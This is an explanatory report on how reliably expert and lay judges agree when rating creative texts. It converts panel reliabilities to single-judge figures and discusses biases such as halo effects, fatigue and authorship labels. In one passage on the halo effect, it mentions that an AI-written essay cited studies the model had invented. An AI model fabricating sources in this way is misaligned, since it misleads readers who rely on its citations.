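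The usual threshold for good agreement in the Consensual Assessment Technique, 0.70, applies to the reliability of the panel's average score. Three judges need an individual reliability of 0.44 to reach it, while ten judges need only 0.19. Two panels can therefore pass the same threshold even though one has much less reliable judges.

### Ten poets and 106 students

In the poetry study by Kaufman and colleagues, ten published poets and 106 students rated 205 poems for creativity. The students had written none of the poems. Cronbach's alpha was 0.832 for the poets and 0.935 for the students, so the students seem at first to have agreed more closely than the poets.

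The students' alpha (0.935) is higher than the poets' (0.832) only because there were 106 students and 10 poets. The inverse formula gives the reliability of a single judge, which is 0.832 / (10 − 9 × 0.832), or about 0.33, for a poet and 0.935 / (106 − 105 × 0.935), or about 0.12, for a student.

Kaufman and colleagues made a similar correction by calculating what alpha would be with ten raters in each group. The students' figure fell to 0.575, which matches the formula. But they also adjusted the poets' figure, to 0.804. The panel already had ten poets, so the adjustment should have changed nothing, and they don't explain why it did. If 0.804 is the right alpha, one poet's reliability is about 0.29 rather than 0.33.

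The table shows what the formula predicts for panels of other sizes, starting from 0.832 and 0.935.

| Judges in the panel | Reliability of the poets' average | Reliability of the students' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

About eight poets are enough for a reliability of 0.80, and about 18 for 0.90. With the lower estimate of 0.29 for a single poet's reliability, the numbers are about ten and 22. Extra judges help most when there are few to begin with. Going from one poet to three raises reliability by 0.27, while going from eight to 18 raises it by only 0.10.

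### What a reliability of 0.33 means for a decision

Few people have a feel for what a reliability of 0.33 means, so it helps to turn it into choices between two poems. Assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If two judges' scores correlate at r, the probability that they put a randomly chosen pair of poems in the same order is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

(The arcsine is in radians.) For two poets with r = 0.33, this comes to about 61%. Two people tossing coins would manage 50%.

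A poet would agree more often with an ideal consensus, meaning the average score from an unlimited number of similar poets, than with another poet, because the consensus is free of the errors in one poet's scores. One poet's scores correlate with this consensus at the square root of 0.33, or about 0.58. By the same formula, a poet with that correlation would prefer the same poem as the consensus about 70% of the time. The average of all ten poets would do so about 87% of the time. Agreement is weaker among the students. Two of them would order a pair the same way about 54% of the time, and one would match the students' own consensus about 61% of the time.

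These percentages are averages over easy and difficult pairs. A poet would nearly always rank an excellent poem above a terrible one, but would do little better than chance with two poems of almost equal merit. If the editor were as reliable as one of the poets, and her pairs of stories were as hard to judge as random pairs of poems, about three of her ten choices would go against the consensus of similar editors, and she would not know which three.

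### Reliable panels that disagree

The students' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with the poets'. Noise cannot explain a figure this low, because if the two groups had been judging the same quality, the correlation would still have been about 0.88 (the square root of 0.832 × 0.935) after allowing for the errors left in their averages. The students agreed with one another, weakly but detectably, on something different from what the poets agreed on.

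The students also gave higher scores, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the poets had higher standards. That may be so, but the instructions required an even spread over the six levels, which would give an average close to 3.5, and the students may have ignored this requirement. There may also be an error in the data, because the paper lists a highest average rating of 6.88 from the students on a scale that stopped at 6.

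Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a starker case in an existing collection of 1,600 news summaries by 16 computer systems. Three experts and five online workers had scored every summary. On coherence, the experts' average score had a reliability of 0.79 and the online workers' had 0.83, but the two averages correlated at only 0.04.

The online workers' scores varied significantly with the news article being summarised, so they were not answering at random. But which system wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their average scores, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the quality scored. Despite their excellent reliability, the online workers' scores were therefore almost useless for identifying which system wrote the best summaries. Narayanan concludes only that the panels are not interchangeable,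 not that the experts were right. The experts had also seen each other's scores before their final round, which probably made them agree more than they would have on their own.

### How the choice of coefficient changes the verdict

Two coefficients from one study can point to opposite conclusions, sometimes because they measure different things. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, Ishiguro, Sato and colleagues (2022) asked 88 Japanese undergraduates to write three haiku each in 30 minutes, on the themes of crocuses and a spring breeze. Five experts and teachers in haiku and language scored the poems from 1 to 5 on criteria such as rhythm, novelty and the use of the traditional season word. Ishiguro and colleagues reported alphas above 0.80, which they called good, and ICCs below 0.20, which they called quite poor. They left the haiku scores out of the rest of their analysis.

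The alphas appear to describe the criteria and not the judges, because they come straight after an analysis of how the criteria group together. A high alpha of this kind means that a haiku with a good score for one criterion tended to get good scores for related ones. The judges could still have disagreed completely about which haiku were good, so the alphas don't show that they put the haiku in the same order but used different parts of the scale.

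The ICCs measure the judges' absolute agreement and apply to the average of all five judges. By the inverse formula, an ICC of 0.20 for five judges corresponds to less than 0.05 for one. Because the paper gives no consistency ICC for the judges, readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from some judges being stricter and how much came from judges preferring different poems.

The same undergraduates also made pictures from cut paper, which five art experts scored. These scores had an alpha of 0.95 and an ICC of 0.75, which implies an ICC of about 0.38 for a single judge. The alphas for the haiku and the pictures were both high, so a reader could not have told from them alone that only one set of scores was usable.

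Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, collected 10,449 answers from schoolchildren to prompts such as "What is a surprising way to use a backpack?" Five trained judges scored the originality of every answer from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.844, which is good consistency. For the same judges, an ICC that counted only identical scores as agreement was 0.224.

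All five judges gave the same score to only 588 of the answers, or about 6%. In one of the worst disagreements, scores ranged from 1 to 5 for a child's answer about a toothbrush: "When it is alive it can brush your own teeth". The average of the five scores was still good enough for the researchers' main purpose, studying how originality relates to other things, but it would be a poor basis for admitting only children above a fixed score to a programme. Part of the gap between 0.844 and 0.224 may also come from comparing a panel with an individual. The alpha of 0.844 is for the average of five judges and implies a consistency of about 0.52 for one, whereas Dumas and colleagues do not specify whether 0.224 is for one judge or for five.

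Readers can't interpret a reliability coefficient such as 0.85 unless they know whether it covers judges or criteria, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and whether it applies to one judge or to an average.

### When there is only one judge

None of these coefficients can be calculated from one judge's scores. If the editor scores twenty stories, her scores will vary, but separating the variation due to the stories from the variation due to her requires another judge's scores for the same stories. The same is true of any study with only one reader per story.

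The editor could measure her consistency with herself by scoring the stories again a month later and comparing the two sets of scores. This can be much higher than her agreement with other people. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, students rated twice how dominant strangers' faces looked. Each student's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, but the ratings of two different students correlated at 0.37.

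The editor could also borrow a figure from published research, but there is little reason to choose one over another. The studies of poems and pictures imply single-judge reliabilities of below 0.05 for the haiku, 0.33 for the poets and 0.38 for the cut-paper pictures, and each figure depends on the works as well as the judges. If she is as reliable as one of the poets, about two-thirds of the variation in her scores does not reflect what similar editors would agree on. She may be much more or much less reliable than that. Her error is probably large, but nobody can measure it without a second reader.

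## How much do expert judges agree about creative texts?

Experts who judge the same creative texts usually agree only weakly or moderately. The reliability of a single judge, calculated from panels' figures, ranges from below 0.05 for experts scoring haiku to about 0.63 for experts scoring schoolchildren's personal narratives. An editor with no second reader needs to know why these figures vary so that she can choose a sensible estimate of her own reliability.

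### A compilation of published figures

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one language model can convey a quality of a text, such as "joke ends with surprise", to another. To compare the models with people, they searched for published measurements of human agreement on the same qualities. They called agreement of 0.80 or above high, 0.40 up to 0.80 moderate, and anything lower low. When a study gave a figure for a single judge, they used that figure.

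Measurements of human agreement were available for 679 of the 1,205 qualities that models could already convey or were getting better at conveying. Agreement was high for 4% of these, moderate for 43% and low for 53%. Measurements were also available for 37 of the 65 qualities that models seemed unable to convey. People agreed more on these, with low agreement for only 24%, but there are too few of them to change the overall percentages much.

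These percentages are rough. The qualities come from press releases, mathematics and peer review as well as jokes and fiction. A language-model agent ran the searches, though a second pass checked every statistic against the original paper. Many matches are loose, because a study may have measured agreement about a whole joke when the quality concerned only its timing. The percentages also count qualities rather than studies, so one study can count many times. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW) alone supplies 131 of the 357 low verdicts and 50 of the moderate ones. Without it, the share of low verdicts would be 45%.

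Some of the verdicts of high agreement are too generous. Nine of the 28, all for qualities such as rhythm and metre, are based on the ten poets in the study by Kaufman and colleagues. The poets' alpha of 0.83 is for the panel's average rating of creativity. The reliability of a single poet's rating is 0.33, which would count as low.

### Stories, poems, jokes and ideas

The compilation by Spangher and colleagues includes several studies of creative work. Toplyn and Amir (2026) asked seven joke writers to rate how funny 80 texts were, and Amir and colleagues (2026) asked three comedians to rate how original 240 jokes were. Meaney and colleagues (2021) collected lay readers' ratings of 10,000 short texts. Chhun and colleagues (2022) compiled HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories with ratings that include surprise and empathy. Leonard (2026) examined how consistent script evaluations are at the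 Black List, a screenplay platform, in a post in the platform's own newsletter. Shahid and colleagues (2025) had two experts rate the novelty of 51 research ideas.

The table lists these with studies from earlier sections and two studies of short Persian literary texts, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, and Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*. Where a figure gives the reliability of a panel's average rating and the panel's size is clear, the last column converts it to the reliability of a single judge with the inverse Spearman–Brown formula. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha need no conversion because they already describe agreement between individual judges. They are on a slightly different scale from the converted figures, so small differences between rows mean little.

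| Form | Study | Judges | Texts | Reported agreement | One judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Baer and colleagues | 13 experts | 103 stories by eighth-graders | Cronbach's alpha 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Stories | Baer and colleagues | 13 experts | 103 personal narratives by eighth-graders | Cronbach's alpha 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Stories | Chakrabarty and colleagues (TTCW) | 3 experts per story | 48 stories, 36 of them by models | Mean kappa 0.41 | 0.41 |
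| Stories | Chhun and colleagues (HANNA) | Panel size not in the compilation | 1,056 stories | ICC of averages: 0.28 for surprise, 0.34 for empathy | Lower than these |
| Screenplays | Leonard | Black List evaluators | Scripts on the platform | ICC 0.29–0.37 | Type of ICC unclear |
| Poems | Baer and colleagues | 13 experts | 102 poems by eighth-graders | Cronbach's alpha 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Poems | Kaufman and colleagues | 10 published poets | 205 poems by students | Cronbach's alpha 0.83 | 0.33 |
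| Poems | Ishiguro and colleagues | 5 experts and teachers | Haiku by 88 students | ICC of averages below 0.20 | Below 0.05 |
| Short literary prose | Modarres and colleagues | 5 graduate students | 200 Persian texts, half by GPT-3.5 | ICC of averages 0.40–0.56 | 0.12–0.20 |
| Short literary prose | Tourajmehr and colleagues | 2 annotators | Apparently the same 200 texts | ICC 0.42–0.78 | Type of ICC unclear |
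| Jokes | Toplyn and Amir | 7 joke writers | 80 texts, rated for funniness | Krippendorff's alpha 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Jokes | Amir and colleagues | 3 comedians | 240 jokes, rated for originality | Kappa 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Jokes | Meaney and colleagues | 20 lay readers per text | 10,000 texts, rated for funniness | Krippendorff's alpha 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ideas | Shahid and colleagues | 2 experts | 51 research ideas, rated for novelty | Kappa 0.64 | 0.64 |
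| Ideas | Dumas and colleagues | 5 trained researchers | 10,449 answers by children | Cronbach's alpha 0.84 | 0.52 |

A text's form is a poor guide to how well judges will agree on it. Agreement on poems alone ranges from below 0.05 to 0.34. The best evidence that form matters comes from Baer and colleagues, because they had the same 13 experts judge poems, stories and narratives by pupils of the same age. The experts agreed much less about the poems than about the other two. The poems may also have varied less in quality, which would lower measured agreement even if poems are no harder to judge.

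Baer and colleagues also estimated agreement by picking three pairs of judges at random for each kind of writing and correlating their scores. They expected a more conservative result than alpha, but the average correlations were 0.76 for stories, 0.79 for narratives and 0.66 for poems, all well above what the alphas imply. If every pair of judges had correlated at 0.66 on the poems, alpha would have been about 0.96 instead of 0.87. The chosen pairs may have agreed unusually well, since they were only three of 78 possible pairs. The table uses the alphas because they include all 13 judges.

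Professional comedians agreed moderately at best about jokes, and their scores for originality had an average rank correlation of only 0.24. Agreement about screenplays was no better than in scientific peer review, where a 2010 analysis by Bornmann and colleagues, also in the compilation, found a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34 across 48 studies. Weak agreement is therefore common when experts judge complex work, including work outside literature.

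### Two studies of the same Persian texts

The two Persian studies share three researchers and apparently the same texts, but give very different impressions of how much judges agree. Half of the 200 texts came from Persian websites and half from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The texts are about love, longing, friendship, hope and despair, and many are a single sentence, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes."

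For *CLIN*, the later study, five graduate students, all native Persian speakers, attended a calibration session and then separately scored every text from 1 to 3 on six qualities. Modarres and colleagues report an ICC of 0.395 for originality. This figure is for the average of all five students' scores and counts differences in strictness as error. For one student, the inverse Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.395 / (5 − 4 × 0.395), or about 0.12.

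| Quality | Average of five students | One student |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 0.557 | 0.20 |
| Fluency | 0.491 | 0.16 |
| Creativity overall | 0.489 | 0.16 |
| Emotion | 0.415 | 0.12 |
| Attractiveness | 0.399 | 0.12 |
| Originality | 0.395 | 0.12 |

Differences between the texts that all the students recognised therefore explained only 12% to 20% of the variation in one student's scores. Even the average of five students' scores had a reliability below 0.70, the usual threshold in the Consensual Assessment Technique. The students were not literary experts, and each gave 1,200 scores in about two hours, or one every six seconds, including reading time.

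In a 2025 study by Tourajmehr and colleagues, two annotators answered three questions about each of four qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), which measure agreement, were between 0.69 and 0.78 for GPT-3.5's texts and between 0.42 and 0.69 for the human-written texts. The study calls this strong agreement, which is fair for the model's texts but generous for the human-written texts, where the ICC was 0.42 for fluency and 0.45 for flexibility.

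The 2025 paper does not specify whether its ICCs apply to one annotator or to the average of two. If they apply to the average, one annotator's reliability was between 0.27 and 0.64. The two annotators would still have agreed more than the five students, so the type of ICC can't explain the whole gap. Differences in how strictly people rated could explain some of it, if the 2025 ICCs ignored those differences.

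If the texts were the same, the spread of quality can't explain the gap either. The difference in judges is a more likely reason. Tourajmehr and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the questions and scored the texts themselves. They also revised the questions after pilot sessions and held calibration meetings, so the annotators knew what each question was meant to capture. Five students with one calibration session had much less chance to develop a shared interpretation. The high ICCs are good evidence that two people who built a scoring scheme can apply it in the same way, but weak evidence that an outside reader would give the same scores.

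The scoring schemes also differed. The 2025 study asked three questions about each quality, and combining the answers would cancel some of the noise in any one of them. The two figures for fluency measure agreement about different things, because fluency in the 2025 study meant correct, natural Persian that would suit a literary text or a conversation, whereas in *CLIN* it meant the number of ideas in a sentence.

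### Why some groups agree more than others

**Spread of quality.** Agreement figures rise when the texts vary more in quality, as in the study by Baer and colleagues. The 2025 Persian study may show the same effect within one pair of annotators. Their ICC on fluency was 0.78 for GPT-3.5's texts but only 0.42 for the human-written texts. The native speakers probably made few grammatical errors, so their texts would have differed little in fluency, while the model's may have varied more.

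The TTCW results also fit this explanation. The experts agreed more about subtext than about coherence, although subtext sounds like the vaguer idea. Nearly all the New Yorker stories passed the subtext test and nearly all the models' stories failed it, whereas many of the models' stories passed the coherence test. An editor who compares two good models of late 2026 is likely to see much smaller differences in quality, so she should expect less agreement with a colleague than is reported in studies that mix excellent and poor writing.

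Judges tend to agree more on whether a feature is present than on how well it works. In the compilation by Spangher and colleagues, three trained coders reached an alpha of 0.82 on whether television scenes contained parody, and two judges reached 0.78 on the meanings in a pun. Experts classifying unreliable narrators, whose accounts a reader has reason to doubt, had kappas between 0.71 and 0.75. These figures are far above the comedians' 0.19 for originality. The ratings by Meaney and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they cover two questions about the same 10,000 texts. Alpha was 0.52 for how offensive a text was and 0.12 for how funny it was.

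A concrete definition doesn't guarantee agreement. The students in the *CLIN* study had a definition of fluency that was close to a count of ideas, with a score of 1 for one idea, 2 for two, and 3 for three or more. They agreed no better on fluency than on overall creativity. They may have differed over what counts as a separate idea in a metaphor about a sea, a heart and a pair of eyes.

Spangher and colleagues warn that the high agreement figures on the qualities their models failed to convey come almost entirely from trained coders with a fixed codebook. This makes it hard to separate the effect of concrete criteria from the effect of training. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) describes a study in which five people with backgrounds in psychology were briefly trained before rating 20 drawings. Their ratings correlated with those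 of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity. The study had no untrained group, so it is unknown how much the training contributed to this agreement.

Expertise has a less predictable effect. The poets agreed more closely than the students who rated the same poems did. But Dumas and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Lu and Luh in which expert design engineers agreed less than non-experts about students' designs. They suggest that the engineers had built up different knowledge over their careers, or that they put less effort into judging student work. Novelists from different traditions might also disagree because their knowledge differs, while teachers from the same writing programme might agree partly because they have learned the same preferences.

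Some differences between published agreement figures come from the number of judges or the choice of coefficient, not from the judges' opinions. Spangher and colleagues report an alpha of 0.40 for the seven joke writers. They define alpha in their tables as Krippendorff's, which would make 0.40 a moderate level of agreement between individuals. But they use the same symbol for the poets' 0.83, which is a Cronbach's alpha. If the 0.40 were also a Cronbach's alpha, one writer's reliability would be only 0.09.

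### Which answers divide judges?

All the figures so far summarise whole sets of texts, but judges disagree more about some texts than others. Dumas and colleagues tried to predict which of the 10,449 children's answers would divide their five judges. They measured disagreement about an answer by the variance of its five scores. They fitted a regression model, a formula that estimates one quantity from others, using features of the task, the answer and the child, alone and in pairs. The method discards predictors that add little, and the final model kept 17, which together accounted for 72% of the variation in disagreement.

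Originality was the strongest predictor of disagreement, with judges tending to disagree more about less original answers. Software measured originality as the distance in meaning between the answer and the prompt, so it did not depend on the judges' scores. When a child gave "screaming" as a surprising example of something loud, the scores ranged from 1 to 3. Dumas and colleagues suggest that judges who worked in a creativity laboratory were most alert to highly original ideas and so agreed on them more readily. The pattern was weaker for children whose schools had identified them as gifted. One of them completed "At a sleepover, we…" with "Studied" and received scores from 2 to 4, perhaps because some judges took the answer as a clever reversal and others as a plain statement.

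Longer answers also caused more disagreement. One child proposed taking a light bulb apart and attaching the inside to a lunch pail, to keep the food warm and make it easier to find things. The judges' scores ranged from 3 to 5, perhaps because they saw different parts as the main idea. The judges also disagreed more on prompts that asked for a use of an object than on the other two tasks. They disagreed more about answers from younger children and from boys, although they knew nothing about who had written each answer.

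The 72% figure measures how well the model predicts the size of a disagreement, not which judge is right. Dumas and colleagues also fitted and assessed the model on the same answers. Their method is designed to avoid fitting accidental patterns, but a new set of answers would be a better test. The features that predict disagreement about sentences by children aged 8 to 12 may not predict it for stories by language models.

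It is more plausible that complexity in general makes agreement harder. Dumas and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Forthmann and colleagues in which judges disagreed more when they gave one score to a whole set of ideas than when they scored ideas separately. A single score for a short story also combines judgments of several things, such as plot, dialogue and ending. Yet the students agreed poorly even about the Persian texts, which were very short.

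### Do experts agree above 0.70?

Psychologists who study creativity often describe agreement between experts as strong. Baer and colleagues write that alphas typically exceed 0.70 and often reach 0.90 or higher. Kaufman, Baer and Cole put the usual range at 0.80 to 0.90 and note that alpha rises with the number of judges. Agreement may well be strong for panels, but Kaufman and colleagues mention that panels often have ten or more experts. For a panel of ten, these alphas are much lower when converted to the reliability of a single judge.

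| Reliability of a ten-judge average | Reliability of one judge |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |

Non-experts can also rate creative work with high reliability. Kaufman and colleagues recount an experiment by Amabile in which 14 people without art training rated 20 collages. The panel's reliability was 0.93, or about 0.49 for a single rater, which is higher than the figure for a single published poet judging poems.

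Much of the writing judged in this research comes from children or students. In Kaufman, Baer and Cole's study, 205 college students had ten minutes to write a story titled "2305" or "Execution". Some students presumably wrote far better than others under these conditions, and judges can agree on such large differences without agreeing on small ones.

The published record is probably also selective, because studies with poor agreement are less likely to produce publishable results. Some cases of poor agreement have been published, such as the composers' ratings of children's music and the haiku scores.

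Pairs of experts sometimes agree above 0.70. The two experts who scored each text for *RAVEL* had a kappa of 0.71, and some random pairs of judges in the study by Baer and colleagues agreed even more closely. But no one-judge figure in the table of studies above reaches 0.70, and the highest come from children's writing and ideas. For an editor comparing competent stories by two models, the poets' 0.33 is a more cautious guess than the 0.55 for children's stories, and the true figure could be even lower.

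## What distorts one person's judgement?

A lone evaluator makes the same kinds of mistakes as a member of a panel, but she has no colleague's scores to expose them. Her standards can drift from week to week, or she may score everything too high or too low. One vivid feature of a story can colour her opinion of the rest of it, and the story she read just before can affect her judgement too. She may be tired, want one model to win, or know or guess who wrote each piece. Researchers have repeatedly tested how knowing or guessing the author affects judgements of stories and poems. For several of the other influences, the closest evidence comes from judgements of essays, news summaries or faces.

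### Inconsistency over time

Intra-rater reliability is how closely one judge's scores match when she scores the same texts twice. Her mood, attention and recent reading change in between, and so does what she means by a 6. If the editor were as consistent about stories as the students in Kramer and colleagues' study were about faces, with a correlation of 0.62, she would put a random pair in the same order about 71% of the time. She would change about three of her ten choices on a second reading. Model A's seven wins could become as few as four or as many as ten, depending on which pairs changed.

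Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, a study mainly of LLM judges, write that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no data on how consistent each human judge is when rating the same text again. They contrast this with essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnosis, where researchers routinely report this consistency, known as intra-rater reliability.

In one collection they used, the news summaries that Narayanan also examined, three experts scored the same texts twice. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, so at least one of them must have changed many scores. But they had seen each other's scores in between, so the increase reflects how far judges move towards their colleagues. A judge working alone could drift more or less than this.

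### Severity and leniency

A severe judge gives lower scores than other judges do to the same texts, as the published poets did compared with the students. This difference does not affect the editor's comparison, because she reads all twenty stories herself.

An evaluator can also be stricter about some texts than others. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 readers to score the logic of two essays on one topic, without telling them that a person had written one and an AI system the other. Readers who had first received instruction in logical reasoning gave the human essay 3.78 on average, while the other readers gave it 4.20. For the AI essay, the averages were 3.46 and 3.56, a difference small enough to be chance. The instruction seems to have made readers stricter about only the human essay. An editor who has just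 taught a workshop on endings might become harsher towards whichever model writes weaker endings.

Pairwise comparison avoids differences in level. Statistical correction for severity needs several judges, so it can't help her.

### Halo

A halo effect occurs when one striking quality of a text influences the scores for its other qualities. For example, a witty first page may make the editor more forgiving about the plot. Cun and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasons readers gave for their scores. Among instructed readers who scored the human essay higher, 82% mentioned only strengths in the human essay, and 32% mentioned only weaknesses in the AI essay. Readers who scored the two essays equally usually gave mixed reasons for both. Readers who preferred the AI essay praised the studies it cited, which the model had invented.

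One-sided reasons are weak proof of a halo, however, because readers may have looked for them only after settling on a score.

Ratings of fiction show a similar pattern. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two stories of about 200 words. They rated its creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it, and how likely they were to recommend it. The four ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.918, which implies that any two of them correlated at about 0.74 on average. With only two stories, most of this correlation must come from differences between readers. Someone who enjoyed a story also tended to call it original. A halo would produce that result, but so would a general habit of giving high scores.

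The halo effect also weakens a rubric such as the TTCW, because errors in the separate answers won't cancel out if one impression pushes them all in the same direction. The editor can reduce this by judging every story on one criterion before moving on to the next criterion, and by quoting a line to support each score. This takes far longer, and she will still remember whether she enjoyed the middle of a story when she judges its ending.

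### Order, contrast and fatigue

An evaluator may think better of a competent story after reading a dreadful one than after reading a brilliant one. Within a pair, the story she reads first may set her expectations for the second. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, shuffled both the order of their pairs and which text appeared on the left. Shuffling keeps order from favouring one kind of text, but it doesn't measure how strongly order affects a verdict on a story.

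Randomizing the order of the stories also protects a lone judge less well than a panel, because she reads each pair in only one order. If the editor tosses a coin to decide which story comes first in each of ten pairs, one of the two models will come first at least seven times in about a third of such experiments. She would do better to put each model first in exactly five pairs and choose those pairs at random.

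As she tires, she may read less closely and rely more on first impressions. Her twenty stories would take 10 to 12.5 hours at the pace of the experts who applied the TTCW. Haverals and Martin gave each participant only five pairs, partly to prevent fatigue, and added two attention checks. Attention can lapse even in a short task. Todasco and Cesare's task took a median of about five minutes, yet 43 of the 300 people they recruited could not correctly identify the author information they had seen. All but one of the 43 answered a question about the story correctly. These lapses are a reason to be cautious about long sessions, but they do not show how tiredness changes a literary verdict.

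### A stake in the result

Researchers who judge their own system usually want it to do well. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites a study in which 432 lay people rated their own AI-generated creations higher, especially when money was at stake. The study was about art, so applying it to a developer who reads a model's stories is an inference, though a plausible one.

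In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, writers never judged their own work, but they still had a stake because they were competing as a group against models that many saw as a threat to their income. One writer was more disappointed at having chosen the AI text than at losing to it, explaining that "you want to always be picking the person". Blind reading protects against such loyalties only while the judge can't tell which text is the AI's. It also doesn't stop a stake from influencing the choice of prompts or the treatment of unclear cases.

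### What a label does to a verdict

Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, to measure the effect of authorship labels. They had GPT-4, now an old model, write its own versions of thirty of the retellings in English translation. The 556 participants chose which text in a pair better matched a named style, such as Cockney or a sonnet.

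| What readers saw | How often they chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|
| No authors' names | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, or between one and two choices in every ten pairs. This difference is usually considered small (Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, is 0.28). GPT-4 won fewer comparisons with correct labels than in blind reading. The drop was less than one choice in ten, but it reduced a modest lead to a near tie.

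The human label also named Queneau and his translator, so some of the shift may come from respect for a famous author rather than prejudice against machines. Haverals and Martin tried other wordings only on LLM judges. They also conclude that labels led evaluators to invert their criteria, praising a feature under one label and faulting it under the other. Only the LLM judges had to explain their choices, so people may not do this.

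*Bot or not*, by the Villanova University psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, separated the effect of the text from that of the label more completely. It appeared in a Cambridge University Press journal in 2026. In the preprint, 1,498 people each read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. Regardless of who had written it, half were told that the author was human and half that it was ChatGPT. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing than the human one, but they rated either story higher when they believed a human had written it. AI stories labelled as human received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Press accounts describe a somewhat different study. For example, Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports 1,682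 participants and six stories each.

PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments, with 27,491 participants, in which an AI label also lowered ratings of a range of poems and stories by ChatGPT. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, apparently a summary of the same research, adds that the researchers tried to reduce the penalty, with little success. The penalty was not significant on every measure in every experiment, so "consistently" in the PsyPost title is a little strong.

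Todasco and Cesare did not find that labelling a story as AI-written reliably lowered its rating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both of their stories, and only the author line varied. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line. The gap between the two labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, which the study was too small to detect, so the AI label may still lower ratings slightly. But if it does, it is hard to explain why stories with no author line were rated lowest.

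The labels did affect how long readers thought the story took to write. Readers guessed 148 minutes when the label named a human and 6 minutes when it named an AI system. Those who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more. Believing that the author worked hard may have raised their enjoyment, but people who enjoy a story may also assume that somebody worked hard on it.

An average penalty near zero doesn't rule out bias in a single judge, because no one else's opinion balances her attitude to AI. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers whose attitude to AI was one standard deviation more positive were 1.17 points more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, and 0.39 points more willing to recommend one labelled as human-written. Readers who disliked AI preferred the stories with human labels, but the difference disappeared among enthusiasts. *Understanding Reader Perception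 Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes research by Schilke and Reimann in which people who viewed AI favourably lost less trust in a writer who disclosed using it.

Labels may have a greater effect when readers care about the person behind a text. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* compares readers' empathy for personal stories by people and by ChatGPT. Readers empathized more with the human stories, by 0.24 standard deviations without labels and 0.60 with them. When ChatGPT wrote a story in response to the reader's own, readers empathized more with ChatGPT's story by 0.47 standard deviations without labels, but this difference disappeared when the stories were labelled. Feeling more for someone who lived through the events is not obviously a mistake, but it becomes one if the reader reports that feeling as a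 judgement of the prose.

In the editor's own comparison, however, models wrote all twenty stories, so a prejudice against AI would lower her opinion of both A and B. Knowing which model wrote each story could still distort her seven-to-three result if she expects the newer or more famous model to be better. The experiments with human and AI labels make such an effect plausible, but they don't show how large it would be.

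### Writers who learned what they had preferred

Knowing who wrote a text can change a judge's criteria as well as her scores. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading MFA programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of fifty well-known authors. Three models from 2024 did the same. Three of the writers then judged each pair of passages with the names removed, and the majority decided.

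When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of thirty living authors, and the experts preferred the AI writing in 62.2% of pairs.

A few weeks later, 21 of the writers took part in hour-long interviews. Each had received fifteen pairs of passages to review. In ten, another judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

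Several writers now doubted the standards they had applied. One recalled "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Others doubted their own ability. A writer who had expected to recognise AI prose was "pretty horrified", and another began to doubt their own grasp of language after losing to an imitation of Roxane Gay. Some now placed the value of literature in the act of writing rather than in the finished text. One described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a machine's output could not replace.

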